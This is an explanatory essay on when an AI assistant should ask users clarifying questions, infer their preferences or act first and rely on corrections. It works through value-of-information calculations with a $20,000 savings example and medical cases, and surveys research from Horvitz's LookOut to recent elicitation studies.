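# When an AI assistant should ask about a user's preferences and when it should infer them, with health and finance as test cases

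## Asking, inferring and acting first

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks, but the requests people send them are often incomplete. Suppose a user writes "put my $20,000 of savings somewhere better" and has never said when they will need the money. The same request could come from someone who has to pay a house deposit in April or from someone saving for retirement in thirty years. The first person wants the money safe and within reach, so a savings account with a higher interest rate would do. The second would probably do better with shares, which fall sharply in some years but have earned more over long periods.

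The assistant can respond in three ways. It can ask the user when they need the money. It can infer the answer from the user's past or from what most people in a similar position want. Or it can act on its best guess and leave the user to fix the result if the guess is wrong. Designers of interactive software have long faced this choice, and it matters more now that some assistants can read their users' email and bank transactions.

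### The three options and their costs

A *clarifying question* is a question an assistant asks to settle what a request means or what the user prefers. *Preference elicitation* is the wider activity of finding out what a person wants by asking questions or having them choose between options. The *attention cost* of a question is the time, effort and interruption it imposes on the user. Asking also delays the task. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), a mathematical study of one person overseeing several AI agents, assigns separate penalties for notifying the person, for the time the person spends answering, and for every period the task remains unfinished.

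Asking a question delays the task and interrupts the user, and these effects can differ a good deal in importance. For the savings request, if the better account pays four percentage points more interest than the present one, a day's delay on $20,000 costs only about two dollars. The interruption may matter more, particularly if nine more questions follow the first. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Value of Information* that excessive questioning frustrates users and undermines the purpose of having an assistant.

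The alternative is to work from an *inferred preference*, which the assistant attributes to the user without asking, based on past behaviour, identity or what most people want. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) gives two example answers to a user who wants a plan to save a little more over the next few months. Without access to the user's accounts, ChatGPT gives advice that would suit a typical household: order fewer takeaways, cancel unused subscriptions and set up an automatic transfer on payday. With the accounts connected, it works from the user's spending since February and proposes a $450 monthly cap on dining, a $300 cap on shopping and an automatic $500 a month into savings. ChatGPT doesn't ask what the user is saving for in either answer. That seems reasonable enough for a household budget, since the user can ignore a dining cap that doesn't suit them,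 but advice about the $20,000 depends almost entirely on what the money is for.

Google has been fairly open about how inferences from personal history go wrong. Its Personal Intelligence feature lets the Gemini assistant draw on a user's Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and search history, if the user switches it on. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, gives the example of a parent who appears in hundreds of photos at a golf course. Gemini might conclude that the parent loves golf, when the parent is only there for a son's sake. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, gives three more examples. Gemini might suggest concerts to a user who bought heavy metal tickets for a brother's birthday, propose an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left, or recommend the sequel to a book the user returned the next day.

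The records in these cases are accurate but incomplete. The error comes from inferring why someone did something from what they did, or what is true today from what was true last year. A savings history can be misread in the same way. An account left untouched for five years could equally belong to someone with no plans for the money or someone who has been saving for a house and is about to buy one.

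*Act-then-correct* means acting on the best guess and relying on the user to notice and fix mistakes. Woodward recommends this when a Gemini response feels off. The user can, for instance, tell Gemini to remember that they prefer window seats. This works well for aeroplane seats, because the traveller knows at once whether the seat is wrong and can correct it in one sentence. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, point out that earlier research on clarifying questions mostly left this option out because it assumed that the conversation ends once the assistant has acted.

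Correction can fail, though. The system may lose the correction. In one of Venkatachary's examples, the user says they don't usually eat steak, and a week later Gemini suggests a steakhouse. The user may also never correct a mistake because nothing looks wrong. If the assistant picks a share fund for the April house-buyer, the balance may well rise for months, and the mistake becomes visible only if the market drops before April. *Over-reliance* is the general name for accepting or acting on something wrong because nobody checked it. It applies both when an assistant acts on its own unchecked inference and when a user accepts the assistant's output without checking it.

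In practice, an assistant can combine these options. An agent in Wang and colleagues' model can keep working while it waits for a reply, continue searching old records for the answer, and withdraw the question if it finds one. An assistant with the savings request could likewise compare interest rates while it waits to hear about the date. Some current products also limit how an assistant can act. ChatGPT's finance feature can read balances, transactions, investments and debts but cannot change anything in the accounts. The feature that Anthropic announced for Claude in November 2026 reads up to 24 months of transactions and cannot move money either, according to Mint's *Anthropic brings bank account connectivity to Claude* (2026). Users of either feature have to move the savings themselves. This gives them a chance to catch a wrong guess before it loses them money, but it depends on their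 ability to see what is wrong.

All three options depend on the assistant's *belief*, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the different things the user might want. It might assign a 70% probability to the user leaving the money alone for a decade and 30% to the user needing it within a year. A belief can cover unknown facts, such as a date, as well as unknown preferences. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model list possible intentions, give each a weight, and revise the weights as the user replies. Acting on an inferred preference usually means treating the most likely intention as certain. That does little harm when all the possible intentions lead to similar actions, or when mistakes are small. In the savings case, the user could lose part of a house deposit if the less likely possibility is true, so the assistant has to consider the size of the possible mistake as well as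 its probability. Decision theory turns this into a calculation that works for the savings request. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz set out the same concern as design principles in 1999, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites them as part of a long history of work on when to ask.

### Missing preferences and missing facts

How much risk to accept is a preference. No one is better placed than the user to settle it, and two people with identical finances can reasonably differ. The date the user needs the money is a fact about their plans, and the assistant may be able to find it in an email from a solicitor. The two overlap when a buyer would happily put off the purchase for a year, because the date is then partly a preference, but they still differ enough to change what an assistant should do.

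Guides for investors treat risk tolerance and time horizon as separate inputs. NASAA, the association of state and provincial securities regulators in North America, tells people to understand their risk tolerance, time horizon and goals before they choose an investment. GetSmarterAboutMoney.ca, a Canadian investor-education site, defines the time horizon as the length of time someone expects to hold an investment before they want the money back. It advises holding less in long-term, high-risk investments as that time runs down, to avoid having to sell when markets are low. Chase's *Investing Essentials*, a bank's guide for its customers, also separates risk tolerance from risk capacity, which is the ability to bear a loss, since a person may feel calm about a volatile share but be unable to afford its collapse.

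An assistant that asks only "how much risk are you comfortable with?" can get an honest answer, follow it, and still put money the user needs for a house deposit in April into shares, because it doesn't know when the money is needed.

Medical requests also depend on both facts and preferences. Suppose a user with back pain asks which painkiller to buy. The assistant needs to know whether they already take a blood thinner such as warfarin, because taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. It needs this fact to know which options are safe. To choose among the safe options, it needs the user's preferences, such as whether they would accept some drowsiness in return for more relief.

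*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates hard constraints from preferences in an experiment on everyday decisions. In one scenario, the user must have a smart lock installed within a week, which is a hard constraint. Whether they would rather fit it themselves or have someone do it is left open, and either choice can meet the deadline. The mistakes the researchers plant in the assistant's answers break a constraint but respect the preferences the user has just stated, so an answer can look tailored to the user and still be wrong.

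How well inference works also depends on the kind of information that is missing. Records can sometimes settle a fact. In Wang and colleagues' running example, an agent buying supplies for a manager may find a missing specification in earlier orders and so not need to ask. Statistics about other people are much less useful for this. Most people with back pain do not take warfarin, but an assistant that assumed this of everyone would be wrong about those who do. Records rarely offer more than hints about preferences, and asking can fail too, because some people don't know how much risk they can tolerate until they have watched an investment fall.

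### Why health and finance are the hard cases

Most requests do not call for this much care. Dong and colleagues begin with a user who asks for a flight to London without giving a budget, a preferred departure time or a view on layovers. A wrong guess might mean a long layover. They argue that an assistant should weigh how ambiguous the request is, how bad a wrong action would be, and how much effort a question demands of the user. Their high-stakes example is medical diagnosis.

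A mistake with the savings could cost a household much of what it has, and some of the damage would be permanent. The user can sell the share fund, but only at that day's price, and a user who has to sell after a fall can't wait for the price to recover. A dose of medicine can't be undone once the user has taken it. Acting first and correcting later is much less appealing in such cases, because it may be too late to correct the mistake by the time the user objects.

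In health and finance, what most people want is also a weaker guide to what a particular user wants. Two customers with the same age, salary and balance may need their money at very different times, one in four months and the other in forty years. Patients with the same complaint differ in what else they take and which side effects they would tolerate. A default that suits the majority can do real harm to the rest, and an assistant that has only the user's message can't tell which group the user is in.

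Acting first and correcting later relies on the user to notice mistakes. In health and finance, this means depending on the user's judgement about the subject they wanted help with, which is probably the most awkward feature of both fields. A traveller can tell when an assistant has booked an aisle seat instead of a window seat. But a person who asks where to put their savings is often asking because they don't know the options well, which also makes a poor recommendation hard to spot.

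Developers have responded partly by limiting what their assistants guess. Google aims to keep Gemini from making proactive assumptions about sensitive data such as health, according to both Woodward and Venkatachary, though Gemini will discuss such data if the user raises it. Mint reports that Anthropic does not intend Claude to give investment advice. OpenAI holds that a helpful answer about money must account for the person's goals and timing and make clear when more information is needed. A rule against guessing at someone's health protects their privacy, but the assistant still lacks the information. If it may not infer what medication a patient takes, it must either ask or answer without taking that into account.

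That argument supports asking some questions, but it has limits. An assistant should tell a user with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance before asking about their preferences. A saver faced with a dozen questions may give up and leave their money where it is, which can also cost them.

### What each kind of evidence can show

If an assistant already knows the relevant downsides and probabilities, a mathematical model can show which option is best and how the answer shifts when those values change. Showing that the model's assumptions hold in practice requires separate evidence. Wang and colleagues, for instance, assume that the person's answers are always correct.

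Tests of AI models measure how often a model guesses a preference correctly, which is direct evidence about inference but almost no evidence about whether the person would have minded a question. To study whole conversations cheaply, researchers often use a *simulated user*, a language model that is given a hidden preference and told to answer as someone who holds it. This lets them test many policies for asking questions on the same set of users. However, simulated users can be implausibly cooperative. Some experiments in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) remove details from a task and warn the model that critical information may be missing. Whenever the model asks, the simulated user supplies the missing details correctly. A real person might misread the question, not know the answer, or be too busy to reply. Results from such experiments are best read as showing what asking could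 achieve with a patient and perfectly informed user.

Researchers need experiments with people to measure annoyance, trust and how often users catch errors. Zheng and colleagues had 180 online participants work through decisions such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Half of them answered clarifying questions first, and everyone received two answers with a planted mistake and one without. Because the researchers had planted the mistakes, they could see exactly which ones people missed, but participants did not face the consequences of their choices. Experiments on health and financial advice come closer to the hard cases, though researchers cannot ethically let participants come to serious harm.

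Studies of doctors and financial advisers involve decisions with real consequences. Researchers can measure how accurately these professionals infer preferences by comparing what they think a patient or client wants with what that person says they want. Applying the findings to AI assistants requires further argument, because an assistant may have more records but know the person much less well. Professional codes and developers' guidelines set out what advisers and assistants should ask, but do not show whether they comply. Logs of real conversations are the best evidence of what assistants do outside experiments. But a log records only the option the assistant took, so it cannot by itself show how another would have worked out for the user.

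## Theory: when a question is worth its cost

An assistant can put a value on a question by comparing the decision it would make now with the one it would make after hearing the answer. The *value of information* is the expected improvement in the decision, before subtracting the burden of asking. Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues both take the idea from Ronald Howard's article *Information Value Theory* (1966) and Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000). The book deals with sampling problems, such as whether a firm should pay to test more parts before accepting or rejecting a batch. An assistant's question is like one of these tests, except that it takes the user's attention instead of money.

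### What an answer is worth

Suppose a user asks an assistant to put $20,000 of savings "somewhere better", and the assistant believes there is a 30% chance that the user will need the money soon. The assistant also needs to estimate how well each option would turn out. Compared with a savings account, a share fund leaves the user $1,000 better off if they don't need the money soon and $3,000 worse off if they do.

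The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For the share fund, this is 0.7 × $1,000 − 0.3 × $3,000 = −$200. An assistant that has to choose without asking should therefore choose the savings account, which has an expected value of $0. If it asks first and the user answers correctly, it can choose the fund for users who don't need the money and the savings account for those who do.

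| Policy | User needs the money soon (30%) | User does not (70%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share fund now | −$3,000 | +$1,000 | −$200 |
| Savings account now | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ask, then choose | $0 | +$1,000 | $700 |

The answer raises the expected value from $0 to $700, so the question is worth $700. The general formula has the same two parts:

value of information = (average, over the possible answers, of the best expected value after that answer) − (best expected value now)

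*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, by Dong and colleagues, uses the same formula, then subtracts a fixed penalty for each question. Their assistant asks the question with the highest net value and stops when no question has a net value above zero.

Suppose the user has $20 instead of $20,000. All the gains and losses shrink by a factor of a thousand, so the question is now worth 70 cents. The assistant's uncertainty is still 0.88 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. An assistant that ranked questions by *expected information gain*, the average reduction in uncertainty an answer brings, would therefore treat the two requests alike. But if reading and answering the question takes a dollar's worth of the user's attention, the assistant should ask when the user has $20,000 and not when the user has $20.

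Real answers are less reliable than this, since a user may forget a tax bill or misunderstand "soon". Suppose the answer is wrong 10% of the time, whichever answer is true. The assistant then hears "not soon" from 66% of users: 63% who don't need the money soon and 3% who do. The fund is still the better choice for this group, and it adds 0.63 × $1,000 − 0.03 × $3,000 = $540 to the average across all users. Users who say "soon" get the savings account and add nothing, so the value of the question falls from $700 to $540. A lecture in the University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, an engineering course on decisions, uses the same method, a decision tree combined with Bayes' theorem, to value an economist's imperfect market forecasts.

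The question's value keeps falling as more answers are wrong, and it reaches zero when about 44% are. From that point on, even if the user answers "not soon", the chance of a loss is too large for the assistant to choose the fund.

### Why a free, truthful answer cannot hurt on average

An assistant can always ignore the user's answer and do what it would have done without asking. On average, this does exactly as well as acting at once, because the beliefs the assistant might hold after hearing an answer average out to the belief it started with. In the example with unreliable answers, the chance that the user needs the money soon becomes about 4.5% after "not soon" and 79% after "soon". These figures average to the original 30% when weighted by how likely each answer is.

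An assistant that uses the answer can keep its first choice if that is still best and switch if another is better. Its expected result is therefore at least as good as if it had acted without asking, and better if at least one possible answer would make it switch.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove the same thing geometrically. The expected value of each action is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user needs the money. The value of the best available action follows whichever line is highest, so it forms a curve that bends upwards. An average of points on such a curve never lies below the curve, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show the value of information as the gap between that average and the curve.

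Philosophers usually credit the result to I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967, though Frank Ramsey had already proved it in a note that wasn't published until 1990, sixty years after his death. An editor's preamble to Ramsey's note, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, also mentions a 1954 discussion by the statistician L. J. Savage. Good assumed that the decision maker learns something for certain. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (published online in 2022), extends the proof to uncertain information. This extension is useful for assistants because users often say things like "I probably won't need it for a while".

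The guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, considers the conclusion plainly false without them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assume that a question changes only what the assistant knows, so the same actions remain available afterwards and each is worth as much to the user as before. But asking a nervous saver how they would feel about losing $3,000 may frighten them out of an investment they would have been content with. The guarantee also holds only on average. A user can truthfully say that they have no plans for the money, then lose their job a month after the assistant has put it into shares.

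### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The savings example has two actions and one question. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) analyzes a similar choice in LookOut, a program that helped Microsoft Outlook users schedule meetings. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

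Horvitz began with the choice between acting and doing nothing. There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the service or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. Given a value for each outcome, acting is better once the probability that the user wants it passes a threshold:

threshold = harm of unwanted action ÷ (harm of unwanted action + benefit of wanted action)

In the savings request, choosing the share fund counts as acting and choosing the savings account counts as doing nothing. The harm is $3,000 and the benefit is $1,000, so the threshold is 75%. The assistant believes there is a 70% chance that the fund suits the user, so it should not choose the fund.

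Horvitz then added the option of asking the user. Asking an unnecessary question is usually less bad than taking an unwanted action, but asking before a wanted action is usually worse than just taking it. Asking is therefore best when the program is unsure. The program should do nothing if the probability that the user wants the action is below a lower threshold, act if it is above an upper threshold, and ask in between. The table applies this to the $20,000, and each percentage is the chance that the user won't need the money soon.

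| Cost of the question | Savings account without asking | Ask | Share fund without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | below 0.1% | 0.1% to 99.97% | above 99.97% |
| $100 | below 10% | 10% to 96.7% | above 96.7% |
| $500 | below 50% | 50% to 83.3% | above 83.3% |
| over $750 | below 75% | never | above 75% |

The table also shows the trouble with a *confidence threshold*, a rule that the assistant should keep asking until its confidence passes a fixed level. A rule of "ask until you are 90% sure the fund is right" suits this request only if a question costs $300. Dong and colleagues object to such rules because designers have to retune them for each task and because the rules don't account for how serious a mistake would be.

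In Horvitz's account, the thresholds also change with the user's circumstances. An unwanted action is worse when it interrupts someone deep in another task, so the program should be more certain before it acts. An unwanted calendar window is less of a nuisance on a large screen, which lowers the threshold for acting. The threshold is also lower when users are rushed, because they lose more if the program fails to give help they want. Being rushed presumably also makes questions more of a burden, which would narrow the range in which asking is best.

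Horvitz measured how long users read an email before turning to their calendars, and found that the time rose with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve. LookOut used this to delay its offers until the user was likely to be ready. If the user ignored a question, LookOut waited for a time that depended on how likely they were to want help, then displayed an apology and disappeared. Users could also set the values of the outcomes, or the two thresholds, themselves.

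Another of Horvitz's principles is to do less when the program is unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the date of a meeting, it displayed the relevant week and left the user to choose the day. An assistant with permission to move the $20,000 could similarly put it into an easy-access savings account at once and then ask when the user needs it. The user would earn interest while deciding, and the assistant could still move the money into shares later.

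### Acting first and relying on corrections

The analysis so far has assumed that the assistant's choice is final. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues instead model the value of acting as the expected value of the first attempt, plus the expected value of trying again after a correction, minus the burden of the correction on the user.

Cheap, reliable corrections favour acting first. Suppose a question costs $1, undoing a mistake also costs $1, and the user always notices a mistake in time. The assistant puts the $20,000 into the fund. This is right for 70% of users, and the other 30% move the money back. The expected value is 0.7 × $1,000 − 0.3 × $1 = $699.70. Asking first yields $700 − $1 = $699. Acting first is worth 70 cents more because only 30% of users have to correct a mistake, whereas every user would have to answer a question.

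Now suppose that one mistake in ten goes unnoticed. Three users in every hundred then need the money soon but don't notice that it is in shares, and each loses $3,000. That takes $90 off the average, so putting the money into the fund first yields about $610, against $699 for asking. Starting with the savings account and letting users object if they want shares yields about $629, because a user who misses that mistake forgoes only a $1,000 gain. Asking is still clearly better than either. Putting the money into the fund first beats asking only if users miss fewer than about one mistake in 1,300.

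With $20 at stake and the same rate of unnoticed mistakes, the order reverses. Choosing the fund and relying on corrections is worth about 34 cents, while asking loses 30 cents because the question costs more than the answer is worth.

The user also has to be able to undo the mistake cheaply. If they notice only after the market has dropped and getting out costs them $500, acting first yields $550 even if every user catches the mistake. When the user's answer is reliable, a useful rule of thumb is to compare the cost of asking with the chance of a mistake multiplied by the average cost of a mistake. If asking costs $1 and the chance of a mistake is 30%, acting first makes sense only if the average mistake, including those nobody catches, costs less than $3.33. Changing an aeroplane seat before check-in might meet that condition, but a dose of the wrong medicine wouldn't.

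Whether a question is worth asking therefore depends heavily on how often users notice mistakes, which experiments with people can measure. In one of their experiments, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues instead set the chance of a correction to one minus the probability of the assistant's most likely interpretation, so an assistant that is 70% sure expects corrections 30% of the time. That is roughly the chance that the assistant has made a mistake, but a correction also requires the user to notice it. The difference may not matter much for trivia questions, but savers often can't spot a poor recommendation, however unsure the assistant was.

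An unnoticed mistake can also mislead the assistant later. If it takes the user's silence as approval, it will become more confident that the user is happy with shares and less likely to ask next time.

### When high stakes favour asking

Asking makes more sense when the stakes are high, because the value of an answer grows with the stakes, while the attention it takes to give the answer mostly doesn't. Saying "I need it in April" takes as long for $20 as for $20,000. High stakes also make unlikely possibilities worth asking about. If there were only a 1% chance that the user needed the money soon, the assistant would choose the fund if it couldn't ask, but a question would still be worth $30. The same reasoning supports asking a user with back pain whether they take warfarin, even though most people don't.

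However, a larger possible loss does not always make a question more valuable. If the share fund could lose $30,000 instead of $3,000 (say, because the user had borrowed to invest), the question about timing would still be worth $700. Without asking, the assistant would choose the savings account in both cases, so the user would never be exposed to the larger loss. The question is valuable because the answer lets the other 70% of users have the fund. When there is a safe option, a serious danger is mainly a reason to choose that option, and asking reduces the number of people who are given it unnecessarily.

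Large losses strengthen the case for asking when the assistant would otherwise take the risk, or when no option is safe for everyone. In medicine there is often no such safe option, because leaving a condition untreated can also do harm. With the April house-buyer, the assistant would be taking the risk if it had already decided, from the user's age and salary, that shares were the sensible choice.

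Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that the expected benefit of an answer is exactly zero if the assistant's choice doesn't depend on it. Suppose the share fund came out $200 ahead of the savings account even for users who needed their money soon. The fund would then be the better choice for everyone, and the assistant would have no reason to ask when a user needs the money, even though it would still be just as uncertain about the date. Questions about goals and dates are also useless if the assistant recommends the same fund whatever the user says.

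Urgency can also make a question not worth asking, because waiting for the answer does harm. The delay hardly matters for the savings request. If waiting costs about $2 a day in lost interest, the user would have to take most of a year to reply before the delay used up the $700. With crushing chest pain, minutes matter, and even questions about allergies or current medicines can wait until the ambulance is on its way.

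But sometimes the assistant needs to ask a question to find out whether the situation is urgent. A user who asks what to take for indigestion may be having a heart attack, and one short question about whether the pain spreads to the arm or jaw could change the advice from taking an antacid to calling an ambulance. Urgency only rules out questions that would delay a step the user should take whatever the answer.

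### How well the assumptions hold

The calculation needs a value for every outcome, and the assistant often doesn't have one. A $3,000 loss might cause one user to lose their house and only annoy another, and how much the user would mind is often the preference the assistant is missing. In principle, the assistant can treat this as another unknown and assign probabilities to a user who would be badly hurt by the loss and one who would barely mind it. But somebody still has to decide how much worse one outcome is than the other. Dong and colleagues give their assistant 1 point for correctly guessing an animal and 10 for correctly diagnosing any of 15 diseases. They describe their method as free of parameters because nobody has to tune a threshold, but whether a question is worth asking depends directly on those points.

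*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* acknowledges that an assistant rarely knows in advance how much a missing detail will matter to the user, so it has to predict this. In the paper's example, a picture of a family having breakfast, the type of wood used for the table matters a great deal if the picture is for a furniture catalogue and hardly at all otherwise.

Rough values are often good enough when the stakes are high. In the savings example, the question is worth $700 for any possible loss above about $2,300, and $300 if the loss is only $1,000. Both amounts are far more than the $1 the question costs. Precise values matter when the benefit of asking is close to its cost, but a wrong decision then loses the user little.

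Mistaken beliefs are more dangerous, because the calculation assumes that the assistant's beliefs are *calibrated*, meaning that things it gives a 30% probability turn out to be true about 30% of the time. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.1% to the user needing the money soon, when the real figure for such users is 30%. It will value the question at $3. If asking costs $5, it will put the money into shares without asking, for an average loss of $200, when asking would have gained an average of $695. An assistant with too little confidence loses only the $5 it spends on an unnecessary question. A developer who doubts an assistant's calibration therefore has good reason to make it ask more often than its own calculations would justify.

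Language models may also revise their beliefs inconsistently. The proof that free answers can't hurt requires the later beliefs, weighted by how likely each answer is, to average to the present one. Dong and colleagues obtain the later beliefs by showing the model an imagined answer and having it estimate the probabilities afresh, which doesn't guarantee this. A model might start at 30%, move to 90% after "yes" and to 20% after "no", and expect to hear "yes" 30% of the time. Those later beliefs average 41%, not 30%, so at least one of the model's estimates must be wrong, and the value it calculates for the question will be wrong too.

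An assistant may also have no definite probability. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result doesn't carry over to people with imprecise beliefs or desires, at least under the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide. The paper notes that its analysis depends on how one handles decisions made in sequence, which is open to dispute. The problem makes little practical difference to the savings request. If the assistant can only put the chance that the user will need the money soon between 10% and 50%, the question is worth between $300 and $750, and every figure in that range supports asking.

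The comparison also requires the cost of a question to be in the same units as its benefit. Raiffa and Schlaifer treat separately the case in which the cost of sampling and the value of the final decision can be added together, which is easy to accept when a firm measures both in money. It is harder to put a money value on a user's attention. If the user values their time at $30 an hour, a two-minute question costs $1, but this leaves out the irritation of being interrupted. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues count words in one of their experiments. A message costs nothing up to a length the user sets, and the cost then rises to 1 point, the score for a perfect answer, at twice that length. This measure leaves out how personal a question is, so "Are you pregnant?" has no cost, although many people would rather answer a long question about their budget. As with the values of outcomes, a poor estimate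 of the cost does most harm in small tasks, where the cost can easily exceed the benefit.

The assistants in Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues value each question as if they would act straight after the answer. This can make questions that are useful together look worthless. Suppose the share fund is right only if the user has no large purchase coming up and also has other money for emergencies. The assistant gives each condition an independent 60% chance, so the fund has a 36% chance of being right. Learning that no purchase is coming up raises this to 60%, still below the 75% needed to choose the fund. Learning only that the user has emergency money has the same effect. Each question on its own is therefore worth $0, so the assistant asks neither and chooses the savings account. But the two answers together are worth $360, because they would identify the 36% of users who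 should have the fund.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* makes the same point about questions that mainly make a later question possible, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues concede that their one-step estimate is short-sighted. But looking further ahead takes much more computation. With five possible questions and three possible answers to each, an assistant has 15 conversations to consider after one question, 225 after two and 3,375 after three. A simpler solution in the savings example is to ask about the purchase and the emergency money in the same message.

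## Theory: which question to ask

An assistant usually has several questions worth asking, but most users will answer only a few, so it needs a way to rank them. It can rank them by how much the answers would reduce its uncertainty or by how much they would improve its decision, and the two rankings can differ a good deal.

### Measuring information in bits

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a belief is. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

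entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Suppose the assistant with $20,000 to place thinks the money is equally likely to be for any of four purposes: a house deposit in April, a son's university fees this year, the user's retirement, or a gift for a newborn grandchild's twenty-first birthday. The entropy over these purposes is 2 bits. A question's expected information gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer.

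If the assistant asks "Will you need the money within a year?", either answer leaves two possibilities, so entropy falls from 2 bits to 1. This gain of 1 bit is the most that any yes-or-no question can provide. "Is it for your own retirement?" provides less. A yes, which has a probability of one quarter, leaves no uncertainty, but a no leaves three possibilities, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. The average remaining entropy is 1.19 bits, so the gain is 0.81 bits.

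The question "Is the money for you or for someone in your family?" also splits the four purposes evenly and provides one full bit of information. But either answer leaves a 50% chance that the user needs the money soon. Given the share fund's $1,000 gain and $3,000 loss in the earlier example, the assistant should choose the savings account with or without the answer.

| Question | Expected information gain | Value of information |
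|---|---|---|
| Will you need the money within a year? | 1 bit | $500 |
| Is it for you or for someone in your family? | 1 bit | $0 |
| Is it for your own retirement? | 0.81 bits | $250 |

Information gain still has practical advantages. Designers don't need to put a dollar value on every outcome, and an answer that is useless today may help with a later request. It also gives a positive score to questions that are useful only together. In the earlier example of a fund that suits only users who have no large purchase coming up and have other money for emergencies, each question was worth $0 on its own. Each one gains 0.97 bits, so an assistant that ranked questions by information gain would ask them.

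### Gain per unit of attention

Suppose one question yields 0.9 bits of information and takes 5 seconds to answer, while another yields 1.5 bits, which requires at least three possible answers, and takes 30 seconds. If the user has a fixed amount of time, the assistant should usually rank questions by bits gained per second. The short question yields 0.18 bits per second and the long one 0.05. In one minute, the user could answer twelve short questions for at most 10.8 bits, or two long ones for at most 3 bits. The real totals would be lower because later answers partly repeat what the assistant already knows. The ranking can fail when little time remains. With 30 seconds left and only one short question to ask, the long question yields more.

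When there is no fixed budget, the assistant should subtract the cost of a question from its value, as in the earlier examples. Both must be in the same units, so the value can't be measured in bits if the cost is in dollars. Suppose a 5-second question is worth $10, a 30-second question is worth $40, and the user's time is worth $30 an hour. The questions cost about 4 cents and 25 cents, so the short one is worth $9.96 after costs and the long one $39.75. An assistant that can ask only one should ask the long one, even though the short one is worth more per second.

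Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, write the trade-off as a weighted sum of the demands on the user (time and mental effort) and the mismatch between the model's choices and the user's. In their experiments, they avoid setting the weights by giving every method the same five minutes.

### Choosing between two options

Few people can say how much they value quick access to their money on a numerical scale, but most can choose between two accounts. Many elicitation methods therefore offer pairs of options and work out the user's values from the choices. They commonly assume that a user gives each attribute of an option a weight and adds up the weights. The chance of choosing option A over option B then depends on the difference between their scores:

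probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose a user is either cautious, giving quick access a weight of 3 and growth a weight of 1, or ambitious, with those weights reversed. The savings account offers only access and the share fund only growth. The formula gives a cautious user an 88% chance of picking the savings account and an ambitious user a 12% chance. If the assistant initially thought the two types equally likely, it should be 88% sure that a user who picks the savings account is cautious. Seeing the choice gives the assistant 0.47 bits of information about the user's type, less than a full bit because people sometimes choose against their own weights.

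Now suppose the assistant offers two share funds with identical attributes. It has no idea which one the user will pick, so a rule of asking whatever has the least predictable answer would favour this question. But both kinds of user would be choosing at random, and the assistant would learn nothing. Expected information gain deals with this automatically, because it can also be written as

gain = assistant's uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if it knew the user's preferences

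This is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits for the savings account and the share fund, and 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the identical funds.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, used this property to teach robots what people want. Existing methods looked for questions whose answers the robot was most unsure of, without considering how easy a person would find them. In simulations and a user study, the new method produced easier questions and learned people's preferences faster. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) explains that an older method could offer a person two equally good or equally bad options, and adds a rule for when the robot should stop asking. "Easy" here means that the person can choose confidently, so an easy question can still be long to read or unpleasant to answer.

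Adding up weights also assumes that attributes don't interact, which is often false. Quick access matters much less to a saver who has six months' wages in another account. A model can include such interactions, but estimating them requires more answers from the user.

### A medical test case

Questions about a medical decision can be far harder to answer than questions about a savings account. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) studied whether a pregnant woman should have a test for Down's syndrome. Both tests in its model raise the risk of miscarriage, and chorionic villus sampling is riskier than amniocentesis but can be done earlier. Doctors at the time recommended testing to all women over 35, but the study found that the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's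 syndrome.

Decision analysts measure such feelings with a *standard gamble*. They ask whether someone would prefer a particular outcome for sure or a gamble with, say, an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst. They vary the percentages until the person finds the two options equally good. The chance of the best outcome at that point is the value of the sure outcome, on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1.

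The prenatal model had 108 outcomes. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2000) reports that interviewers in this field covered about ten outcomes an hour, so a full interview would have taken about eleven hours. It also cites practitioners who said that inconsistent answers became much more common after the first few questions, as people tired. An earlier approach, in *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (1998), sorted previous patients into groups with similar preferences and used a few easier questions to place each new patient in a group.

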